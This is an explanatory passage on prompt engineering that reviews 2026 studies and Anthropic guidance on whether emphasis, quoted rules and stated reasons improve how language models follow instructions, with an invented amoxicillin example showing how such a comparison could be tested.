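Emphasizing a rule made GPT-4o follow it more often, but not reliably, in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers put one instruction in the system prompt, such as to write at least 10 sentences, and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as to write fewer than 5. In simple cases, GPT-4o followed the system prompt instead of the user's message 47.0% of the time. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised that to 63.8%, far below the 90.8% it achieved when there was no conflict. With longer, more realistic wording, emphasis raised the rate only from 35.8% to 40.7%.

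Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, and may overuse a tool if developers label it "CRITICAL" in the prompt. The company advises developers to tone down such emphasis.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old rules had conflicted with each other or with users' requests. The new prompt replaces detailed restrictions on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

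This is good evidence that many of the rules no longer improved average performance, but weaker evidence that they were all safe to remove. The company had written some of its strictest rules to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files, and a test of coding success might not include enough of those situations to reveal a difference.

### Rules that add information

A rule can also supply information the model needs. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), models had to identify which scenario in a clinical guideline applied to a cancer patient. Adding the guideline's own entry rules to the prompt raised exact agreement with the reference answer from 38.3% to 59.5%. Adding step-by-step reasoning and worked examples did not consistently raise it further. A conventional program that applied the rules reached 79.9%.

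A model may not apply a rule it has been given. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested three models at poker and found that putting the decision rule in the prompt didn't reliably make them follow it. For Claude Haiku, the paper attributes this to difficulty applying the rule, not ignorance of it.

Making a model quote the rule didn't solve the problem either. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) had five models quote the most relevant clause of a regulation before judging whether a case complied. Across ten comparisons, accuracy never rose significantly, and it fell by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the cases the method was supposed to help. Anthropic does recommend having a model quote relevant passages first, but to locate information in long documents.

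### Stating the reason for a rule

Anthropic's main prompting guide advises giving reasons for instructions. For example, it says a ban on ellipses is more effective if the prompt mentions that a text-to-speech engine will read the output aloud. It says Claude can generalize from the explanation. The guide to Claude Fable 5 similarly recommends telling the model who the work is for and what they need it for.

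Neither guide gives results from a comparison between a bare rule and the same rule with a reason. The advice is plausible, because a reason can extend a rule to cases that its author didn't list. A model that knows a machine will read its response aloud can also avoid tables and emoji. These invented instructions show how this could matter for a critical fact, and what a fair test would have to compare:

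| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Bare rule | "Do not recommend amoxicillin." |
| Repeated rule | "Do not recommend amoxicillin. Again, do not recommend amoxicillin." |
| Unrelated reason | "Do not recommend amoxicillin, because the clinic is updating its list of drugs." |
| Relevant reason | "Do not recommend amoxicillin, because the patient is allergic to penicillin." |

All four might stop the model from recommending amoxicillin, but only the last gives it a reason to avoid ampicillin, another penicillin. A test that only counted recommendations of amoxicillin would miss that benefit. The test should also count how often the model avoids safe antibiotics, because a stated reason can also lead the model to apply a rule too broadly.

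The relevant reason in this example is itself a critical fact, as is the detail about the text-to-speech engine in its setting. A reason that only stresses importance, such as "because mistakes are costly," gives no information about which other drugs to avoid. Even if experiments showed that informative reasons work, they wouldn't establish that motivational ones do.

The experiments on coding agents and medication reviews don't settle whether giving reasons helps. McMillan's rule about code comments and Normand and colleagues' note on combined prescriptions both came with reasons, but neither study tested a version without them. In the closest controlled evidence, Sun and colleagues found that explanations made models rely on a passage more, but repeating the passage worked at least as well.

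Research on people gives some reason to expect that a rule's framing matters. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts theories that emphasize authority and social norms with the theory that people obey when the expected penalty is large enough. It cites a study of daycare centers in which late pickups increased after a fine was introduced, because parents treated the fine as a price. By analogy, a model that reads "avoid this drug because it is expensive" might recommend it to a patient who can afford it. That would be right if cost were the only concern, but a mistake if the developer had left out a more important reason.

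### Reasons used in training

Anthropic also uses reasons to train its models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document that explains why the model should act in certain ways. The new constitution replaced a list of standalone principles but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Training on such a document changes the model's weights, so the document can affect conversations whose prompts never mention it. Training can teach a model general reasons, such as why allergies matter, but facts about a particular case, such as a patient's penicillin allergy, have to come from the prompt or from a record the model can look up.

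Evidence about one therefore doesn't apply to the other. To find out whether reasons help in training, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on a set of rules and the other on the same rules with reasons, then compare them in situations that neither text mentions. Comparing Claude models from before and after January 2026 would not be enough, because successive models differ in many other ways.
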